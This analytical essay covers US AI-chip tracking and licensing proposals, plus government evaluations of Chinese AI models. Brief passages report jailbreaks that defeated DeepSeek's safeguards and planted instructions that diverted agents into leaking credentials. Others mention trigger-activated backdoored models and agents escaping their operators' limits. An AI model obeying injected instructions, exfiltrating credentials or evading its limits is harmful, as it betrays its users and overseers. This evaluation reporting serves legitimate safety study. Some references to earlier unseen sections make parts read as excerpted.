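Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, backed it because he wanted confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military," according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, which reproduces the congressional record, shows no later action and no vote by the full House on the bill itself. Its supporters turned to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In late June Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised text of the Act as an addition to the defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill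 by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, MeriTalk reported, but in November negotiators were still considering whether the final version should include the Act. Tim Scott, the last senator whose consent they needed, agreed in early December, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. The Act was then likely to become law, but Congress still had to vote on the final text and the president had to sign it.

Under Huizenga's June text, the Commerce Department has a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that goes abroad. The mechanism has to make it possible to check whether anybody has illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China. Commerce can choose among:

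- auditors who periodically count the chips on site
- a certificate from an American company that still controls the chips, or from another company that Commerce considers reliable
- chips that answer signals from a trusted server, which works out roughly where they are
- any other method that satisfies Commerce

The text also gives Commerce the legal basis for a registry recording the location and current user of each exported chip. Commerce may demand the information it needs from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would require only about ten more officials and cost $12 million through 2031. Companies would do much of the work, and the budget office expects those not already subject to licensing to have the information readily available. Similarly, SWIFT already had the records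 the Treasury wanted, and officials needed only an order to get them.

Some details of the Act favour the United States. It does not apply to chips on American soil, so the record would show which chips companies own in India but not in the United States. An American cloud company in Mumbai could certify its own chips, while its Indian competitor would need Commerce's approval to do the same. Commerce may also vary the requirements by region and company in light of national security, the risk of smuggling and its "foreign policy objectives." It could therefore accept a yearly certificate from one country and demand frequent audits in another that was resisting the United States in a trade dispute.

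The text neither directs nor forbids Commerce to require a kill switch, a limit on where a chip will run, or physical changes to hardware, and it preserves the department's other export powers. Commerce used an old licensing rule to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so a foreign buyer could reasonably want the text to forbid such requirements.

Huizenga's original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025), offered foreign buyers the prospect of looser export rules in return. If Washington could detect smuggling, it could let more countries buy more chips, faster. This is a serious argument, because a government that cannot trace chips has reason to refuse them to everyone in a risky region, much as banks turn away whole groups of customers. The June text keeps only a weak version of the promise, under which the commerce secretary would report any recommendations for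 more flexible rules.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who admits to having no legal background, makes the most direct complaint that the Act is too weak. Rehman rightly points out that owners can move chips before a scheduled inspection, and adds that the main deadline has slipped from 180 days to a year. Rehman also wants the record of chips to be compulsory so that a future treaty could use it. But a treaty would need a different registry, because China would be very unlikely to accept one that Washington kept and that omitted every chip in the United States.

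### Working out where a chip is

The signal method relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, can reply within a few milliseconds. One in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, needs at least 17, however good its connection. A smuggler can delay a reply and make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

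The signature stops another computer in Kuala Lumpur from answering in the chip's place, so the method fails if the smuggler extracts the key. It also cannot distinguish a smuggled chip from one that is switched off, broken or behind a faulty connection. Huizenga's text gives owners reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they must report a problem.

Nvidia's industry group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, recalled Nvidia representatives telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Within weeks, though, Nvidia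 gave it some support by announcing that non-US cloud companies specialising in renting out AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

Nvidia did this before any law required it, while senators were questioning its compliance with export rules. After the finding against Banco Delta Asia, banks had also acted before the law required it. The announcement supports Foster's claim that tracking is possible. It is weaker evidence that tracking would work against an owner who wanted to cheat, since that owner physically possesses the computers running the software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also objects that a tracking function gives attackers something new to exploit.

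### Chips that need a licence

A location report leaves the chip running. Under a scheme that researchers call offline licensing, the chip would stop unless somebody kept giving it permission. One design, by the researcher James Petrie, works roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number.
2. The owner sends that number to a licensing authority, by email or any other route. The chip does not have to be online.
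3. The authority approves a quantity of computing and signs the approval together with the random number, so that nobody can reuse it later or on another chip.
4. The chip checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer has permanently stored in it, and adds the quantity to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works, and when it reaches zero, the chip stops.

Petrie proposes putting about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip so that disabling a few would achieve nothing. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Licensing could also apply only to large training runs, not to ordinary use.

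The hardware would need little space on the chip, but the engineering is unfinished. Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms into those that are ready to use, those that need ordinary engineering, those that need research, and those that are speculative. Cloud billing records are ready to use. Reliable on-chip metering needs research, and Ansari cites a review that found no working prototype. The H100 already has counters for its calculations, but they are meant for finding faults, and the owner's software can access them.

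Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them. If work had begun when the review appeared in April 2026, enough chips would have them sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari also finds throughout the review that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least developed.

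### The chip as a trusted third party

Petrie and colleagues want to use similar hardware for a less one-sided purpose. They point out that two rival states might both accept a limit on AI training, but neither wants the other's inspectors in its laboratories, and they have no third party they both trust. Petrie and colleagues propose building the compliance checks into the chips themselves, an approach they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee.

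Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor that handles everything going in and out. Suppose India has promised not to train any model with more than 10^26 calculations. The second processors in an Indian data centre would count the calculations, combine their counts and sign a statement that the total was below the limit. Another government could check the signature without learning the exact total, the training data or anything about the model's design. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a sensor would erase the signing key, and the chip could no longer produce statements that others would believe.

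That signing key would exist only inside the chip, so nobody would hold it. The politically important keys authorise updates to the second processor's software, since those updates can change the rules the chip enforces. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would hold these keys, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. They also suggest that a chip should stop running unless it is updated regularly, for example every three months.

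That suggestion makes the choice of quorum very important. If *n* states hold keys and an update needs *k* signatures, any *k* states can change the rules, but any *n* − *k* + 1 states can block an update, which would eventually stop the chips. With five states, requiring all five signatures would prevent any group from imposing a new rule on a reluctant member, but one member could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring only one signature would prevent any single state from stopping the chips, but each could rewrite the rules alone. Requiring three would let any three states change the rules or stop the chips.

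Renewing the existing rules could require a signature from any one of the five members, while changing them could require four. This would protect members from a sudden cutoff, but a state that broke the agreement could keep its chips running by signing the renewal itself. With chips that expire, refusing to renew would impose a sanction, whereas until December 2025 one government's refusal to renew could have ended the EU's freeze of Russian reserves.

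The same tension affects a proposal for developers to place powerful models on another country's sealed chips, where people could use the models privately but not copy them. Petrie and colleagues describe this access as irrevocable, and it would have appealed to the European organisations that lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026. But it would be irrevocable only if the developer's government could not withhold the next update.

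Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, though early versions might be less secure. They want enclosures that can withstand attack by a state, with open designs and a supply chain that every party can monitor. Ansari thinks that is the wrong standard and would settle for seals that make tampering visible, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Such seals are much easier to build, but inspectors have to check them in person, and a country can refuse to admit the inspectors.

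### How much each measure would let its operator see and stop

| Measure | What the operator learns | What the operator can stop |
|---|---|---|
| List of owners | Who has how many chips, and where | Nothing directly, but it identifies whom to refuse in future |
| Location reports | Whether each chip is still where it should be | Nothing directly, though a silent chip can cost its owner later sales or support |
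| Renewable licences | Possibly very little, if the chip reports nothing else | Chips that the owner has already bought and installed |

The panopticon and chokepoint effects are easier to separate with AI chips than in finance. A list of owners is mainly a surveillance tool. A licence delivered offline could let the issuer stop a chip while revealing almost nothing about how the owner uses it. The issuer would then have power over an installed chip similar to the power New York banks have over a dollar payment.

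Registry information is less sensitive for the largest data centres, which use so much electricity and give off so much heat that satellites can often find them. A registry would reveal more about small sites and about who owns the chips in large ones. India, for example, might not want Washington to know how many chips its defence ministry has. Any state that expected an enemy to bomb its data centres would worry about disclosing their locations, as Iran worries about telling inspectors where its uranium is.

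Transferring the list to an international body would help with this, especially if the body published only national totals and kept the addresses confidential. Haydn Belfield, whose proposals Ansari surveys, suggests an agency modelled on the IAEA and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A shared registry would keep the United States from gaining an extra source of information, but it would not limit the country's power over supply. Even if a neutral agency in Geneva kept the list perfectly, the United States could still refuse Nvidia a licence to export to Mumbai until it accepted limits on that power too.

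Even an accurate registry would not reveal a problem when a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, because the company neither owns nor moves them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that began to restrict Chinese companies' access to large clusters abroad, and the AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, would go further. Cloud companies will need to check who their customers are, as banks do, and some will probably refuse customers who merely look Chinese, because checking costs money.

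### Chinese chips

Ansari warns that chip-based control is practical only while a few companies and countries dominate manufacturing, and that this period may end at about the time the necessary technology is ready. Growing Chinese supply would weaken the chokepoint because buyers whom Washington refused could go to Huawei. It would also weaken the panopticon because an American registry would not include Huawei's chips. Huizenga's text lets Commerce waive the requirements if, among other conditions, enough foreign chips without such mechanisms are available.

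The argument is sound in principle, and the loss formula for financial services implies that even a small rival can greatly reduce the harm from a cutoff. But the formula assumes that the rival's product does the same job. Smugglers would not move billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into China if buyers there could get equally good ones at home. Even Nvidia's less advanced chips earned it $2.4 billion in the region in the three months to October 2026. Washington can also discourage buyers from using the alternative. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could itself break American export rules, so a Mumbai company that also needs Nvidia chips would hesitate to buy them.

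Chinese AI chips will probably go to China's own companies first, since they will want whatever Huawei can make. India and Turkey may have to wait years for a real choice of supplier, and even then they would not escape tracking, because Beijing could demand the same functions in the chips it exports. They would gain mainly by using each supplier's offer to bargain with the other.

While almost all advanced chips depend on American technology, the United States could by itself impose a chip registry to verify a treaty on AI training, but other countries would have good reason to distrust it. Once China supplies a large share of the chips, a registry without Beijing would miss too many to verify compliance. The two governments would then have to agree on a registry, which would be much harder to arrange, but neither could cut off the rest of the world alone.

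## Shared evaluations of AI models

A chip registry can show who is able to train a powerful AI model, but not what the finished model can do. Finding that out requires an evaluation, a structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour. In one test of hacking skill, evaluators give the model a simulated company network and count how many steps of a break-in it completes. Governments want these tests for safety, and some already run them together. A government that runs them also learns how far behind its rivals are. If a law one day requires models to pass before they go on sale, that government could also decide which companies may sell them.

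### Who tests whom

The main American tester is CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that examined Fable 5's safeguards. It was the US AI Safety Institute until Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, named after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), receives.

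The two institutes have tested American models together before release. Both belong to a network of such bodies that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members include Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. According to NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs, the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its members share methods and run joint tests, but the network can't order a company to submit a model.

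China was not a founding member. In July 2026 it launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* describes it as an attempt to build an alternative, led by developing countries, to American-led groupings.

AI companies also choose their own testers. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 promised to use outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and according to the Associated Press, the administration has not said how it will check that companies comply. The companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them.

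Nearly all of these testers depend on the few American developers that own the strongest models. AISI can study an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and the US government can overrule the developer. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, read literally, would have required a licence even for British government testers.

### What could become a hub

| What a tester needs | Who has it | How hard it is to replace |
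|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Developers, mostly American | Very hard, unless the developer publishes the model |
| Secret knowledge of threats | Intelligence services | Hard for countries without strong services or close allies |
| Private test questions | Whoever wrote them | Easier, since another institute can write its own |
| A certificate that buyers or laws require | The approved auditors or agency | Impossible, if the law names only one |

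Secret knowledge matters because testing whether a model helps someone build a weapon requires knowing the steps at which builders usually fail. Intelligence services know more about this than universities do, and they share it selectively.

Private questions matter because a model may have seen public ones during training and may score well from memory. In July 2026 NIST started a platform that grades models on data their developers can't get elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the questions private also makes results harder for outsiders to check.

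### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and to assess how far foreign models had spread and whether they carried "malign foreign influence." In the first evaluation, published in September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.

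When testers used a common trick to get around the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks themselves. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their work.

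Lutnick presented the study as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." His conclusion went well beyond the evidence. DeepSeek's weak safeguards matter to a company choosing a model, but they are not evidence about other foreign models, such as French or Korean ones.

In one part of the study, CAISI counted how often the models repeated misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party, a measure that could hardly have favoured DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models repeated them four times as often as the American models did. NIST's summary lists no matching count for misleading claims by the American government, on which a Chinese model might have done better.

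The second study, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, is more careful. CAISI (2026) estimated that this model trailed the best American ones by about eight months. To combine nine benchmarks into one score, it borrowed a method from school examinations, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p*(*i*, *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*(*i*) − *δ*(*j*))),

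where *θ* (theta) is the model's ability and *δ* (delta) is the task's difficulty. CAISI then converted ability into points, with every 200 extra points tripling the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about three times in four and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten.

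The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The simple averages below use CAISI's published scores and separate the three benchmarks that were hardest for DeepSeek from the other six.

| Benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Three in mathematics, two in science, one in software | 87.8 percent | 87.2 percent |
| One each in hacking, software and abstract reasoning | 40.7 percent | 56.3 percent |

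A tester could use these numbers to report either a tie or a clear American lead without falsifying anything. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks for its own report, which put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old.

CAISI's choice of benchmarks is easier to defend than DeepSeek's. CAISI committed to its set before it saw the results. Two of the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst use tasks that are not public, so the models are less likely to have trained on them. All four models compared scored at least 90 percent on every mathematics benchmark, so those scores hardly distinguish between them. But outsiders can't rerun the private software test, which CAISI wrote itself.

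CAISI also published a result unfavorable to American companies, which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to promote their products. In 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But in 2026 it found DeepSeek cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

AISI's figures allow a partial check of CAISI's eight-month estimate. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes AISI's finding that V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed American models released four to seven months earlier. On a set of 70 narrow hacking tests, V4 Pro fell between a model from August 2025 and one from November, which puts it five to eight months behind. CAISI's estimate, which covers more subjects, is at the end of that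 range most favorable to the United States. The difference is too small to suggest that either institute cheated. But AISI is CAISI's closest partner, so its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from, for example, a Chinese or Indian laboratory would be.

### Choosing the question

In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published the results a week after the model's release. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, placed Kimi K3 third in the world that month, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well behind the leading American models in hacking. On the simulated company network it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached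 step 28.5. It never took full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, while the best American models did so in about 20.

Both rankings can be right, because they measure different abilities. AISI and CAISI disclosed that they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Customers get those models with the safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores are evidence of which country has the most capable hacking model, which matters in a rivalry between countries. The same experiment also provides evidence of which model a criminal could use tomorrow, which matters for safety, and on that question a police force might worry more about Kimi K3.

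Even if a test's scores are accurate, officials can use it to serve a rivalry by choosing which abilities to measure, which models to compare and what to put in the press release. CAISI's instructions encourage this, because they combine security testing with studies of the international competition in AI.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, describe a similar problem in US export controls. They argue that the government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so the amount of computing used to train a model became a proxy for danger. Officials could then change the threshold for commercial reasons and still justify it on security grounds. Gupta and Reddie's evidence is about computing limits, but evaluations could have the same problem if nobody says in advance which results would count as dangerous.

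A good score may not help a Chinese company much either. In a joint report on Chinese models in November, leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that these models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." They compared the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked, then cost billions of dollars to remove. The worry is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a rare trigger. But it also means that no ordinary test could clear a Chinese model, and politicians who believe this have less reason to care how it scores.

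There is good evidence that officials have used test results to promote American firms, and some evidence that the question behind one part of the 2025 study was lopsided. The claim that CAISI has adjusted scores or designed a benchmark to make Chinese models fail is still conjecture, and CAISI's own cost findings are evidence against it.

### Learning a rival's strengths and weaknesses

CAISI says openly that it studies Chinese models partly to learn what China can do. Most of the models it tested were open-weight, so a university could download them and learn most of what Washington learns from testing them.

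Closed models are different because testing them can reveal information that isn't public. Suppose India and the United States joined a shared testing scheme, and an Indian company submitted an unreleased model. American testers would learn how good the model was, perhaps months before Indian customers did, and which tricks defeat its safeguards. In CAISI's 2025 study, testers got DeepSeek's agents to send out login credentials in a simulated environment. An intelligence service with the testers' instructions could try them on a real company.

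Such a service could easily get the information. CAISI works with the National Security Agency (NSA), and in October 2026 the two published advice with the US cybersecurity agency on what companies should do when an AI agent escapes its limits. The agencies have good reasons to cooperate on this, but a foreign member would remember that when UN inspectors in Iraq cooperated with the NSA, Washington gained information that had nothing to do with weapons. Any claim that an agency has used evaluation results to attack a foreign system is conjecture.

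American companies have their own reasons to refuse foreign testers. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Testing and distillation both involve asking a model thousands of hard questions and recording the answers, so a company would struggle to tell whether a Chinese institute was testing its model or copying it.

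### Refusing or delaying a certificate

No federal law in the United States requires a frontier model to pass a government test before release. The nearest equivalents come from informal pressure. In June 2026, the government halted access to two Anthropic models and got OpenAI to limit the release of a third. The first companies hurt by control over releases were therefore American.

Formal requirements are closer than they were. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI products before purchase. A company that failed would lose government sales but could still sell to everyone else. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Leadership Now Project,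 a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to block the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have promised more oversight of AI companies.

Any of these could become a chokepoint if the market were large enough, only one body could issue the certificate, and a refused company had no quick way to appeal. A single private auditor could hold the same power without a law if insurers or banks insisted on its approval, much as banks avoided Banco Delta Asia before any rule forbade them to deal with it.

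A delayed certificate could do as much damage as a refused one, because models become outdated quickly. If a French company released a model four months behind the best American one and then waited three months for an American certificate, its customers would get a model about seven months behind. The company would have trouble proving unfair treatment, because staff turnover at CAISI could cause a three-month delay without any hostile intent. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

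The Associated Press also reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. If the critics are right, the more immediate danger is a lenient evaluation of a powerful American company. The centre's certificates would also be less trusted abroad.

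In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes advice to companies that CAISI published with the security agencies in October, but this advice does not replace test results. No public evidence links the missing reports to White House pressure, and a centre with $10 million and no permanent director might have stopped publishing them anyway.

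### Why evaluations may be a poor weapon

Several institutes can test the same model at the same time, whereas money has to pass through somebody's books. An evaluation also doesn't become more accurate when more people rely on the institute that ran it, so the network effects that keep banks in the dollar system are weak here. Many governments could afford AISI's budget of roughly $80 million a year. A German hospital choosing a model could read British, Japanese and American results and ignore any that seemed politically motivated.

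Others can also expose a dishonest tester by repeating the test. Carnegie Mellon University published the benchmark that the two institutes used to measure how well Kimi K3 exploits software flaws, so anyone with the model could check the reported score of 32 percent. CAISI likewise reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro to make sure it had set the model up correctly.

Repeating a test is less decisive for agents, because their results vary between attempts. Kimi K3 completed the simulated break-in once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent, a second honest institute making ten attempts would have about a 35 percent chance of seeing no successes. One government could then announce that the model can carry out a complete attack, and another that it can't. More attempts would resolve the disagreement, but each can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces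 of text that a model processes.

Judging an agent by its final result can also mislead. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that an agent may appear to have booked the right flight and still have made a huge mistake along the way. To check an evaluation's result, other institutes would need the full record of the agent's steps, and for a hacking test that record amounts to instructions for the attack.

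The duplication argument works best for open-weight models and public benchmarks. It fails for unreleased models, which nobody can test without the developer's permission, and for certificates that only one office can legally issue. If an American office wrongly refused to certify a French company's model, a French institute could prove the mistake, but the company still could not sell the model in the United States.

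Both governments share an interest in avoiding accidents. Chinese officials have also warned about AI's threats to security, and a model that attacks computers without instructions could do so in any country. Each government therefore has a strong reason to want honest tests of everybody's models, but a much weaker reason to reveal how capable its own models are, particularly when the gap between the two countries is "narrow and fragile," as the China scholar Samm Sacks told the Korea Times.

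### Limits on the evaluators

The simplest limit is a narrow mandate. A shared institute could test whether a model helps people build weapons or break into computers, and whether it stays under its operator's control, and leave market share and political opinions to others. Gupta and Reddie want tests based on demonstrated ability to cause harm, with benchmarks that evaluators keep updating as attackers adapt. CAISI could still have published DeepSeek's 94 percent result under such a mandate, but not the count of party narratives or the download figures.

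Open methods are the other common proposal, but they conflict with the need to keep questions secret. A tester can partly resolve this conflict by publishing a digital fingerprint of the questions before the test and the questions themselves after retiring them. Anyone can then check the questions against the fingerprint to confirm that the tester did not swap them after seeing who did well. This would not help with questions about weapons, which no government would publish.

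For governments that distrust each other, Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a sealed part of a chip. It might work like this:

1. Both sides read and approve the test program.
2. The developer loads its encrypted model and the tester loads its encrypted questions.
3. The chip runs only the approved program and releases only the score.
4. The tester compares the model's fingerprint with that of the version the developer has deployed, to make sure the developer has not submitted a tamer one.

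The tester would learn the score and nothing about how the developer built the model, and the developer would not see the questions. Scher and Thiergart think basic versions could be available soon, though existing chips may not withstand attack by a government. They also warn that evaluation science is too young to establish many important properties of a model, however secure the chip is. Their example of a suitable chip is made by Nvidia, and a Chinese developer using it would have to trust an American company's hardware to keep its model secret from the United States.

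None of this protects a company from being denied a certificate for political reasons. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* proposes agreements in which friendly states guarantee each other access to AI, modelled on the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries created after the 1973 oil crisis. A similar agreement on certificates could set a deadline for each decision, require published reasons and let a second country's institute hear appeals. Washington would have to give up some discretion, and in return it would mainly gain other countries' trust in its certificates.

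### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After Xi Jinping met Trump in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Beijing preferred to call the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

An incident channel is easier to agree on than joint testing, because one government can warn the other that an AI agent has escaped without handing over the model. The American advice of October could be a starting point for defining an incident. It covers cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits, as well as near misses. A Chinese company and an American one could report such events in the same terms even if neither would give the other's government access to its unreleased models.

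Joint tests would need much more trust. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying American models, and Chinese state media describe American technology controls as an "AI Iron Curtain." The two governments could start with a test that exposes no secrets and puts none of their own models at risk. For example, each could run the same public benchmark on the same open-weight model, and they could then compare scores. If the scores differed, their experts would have to find out why.
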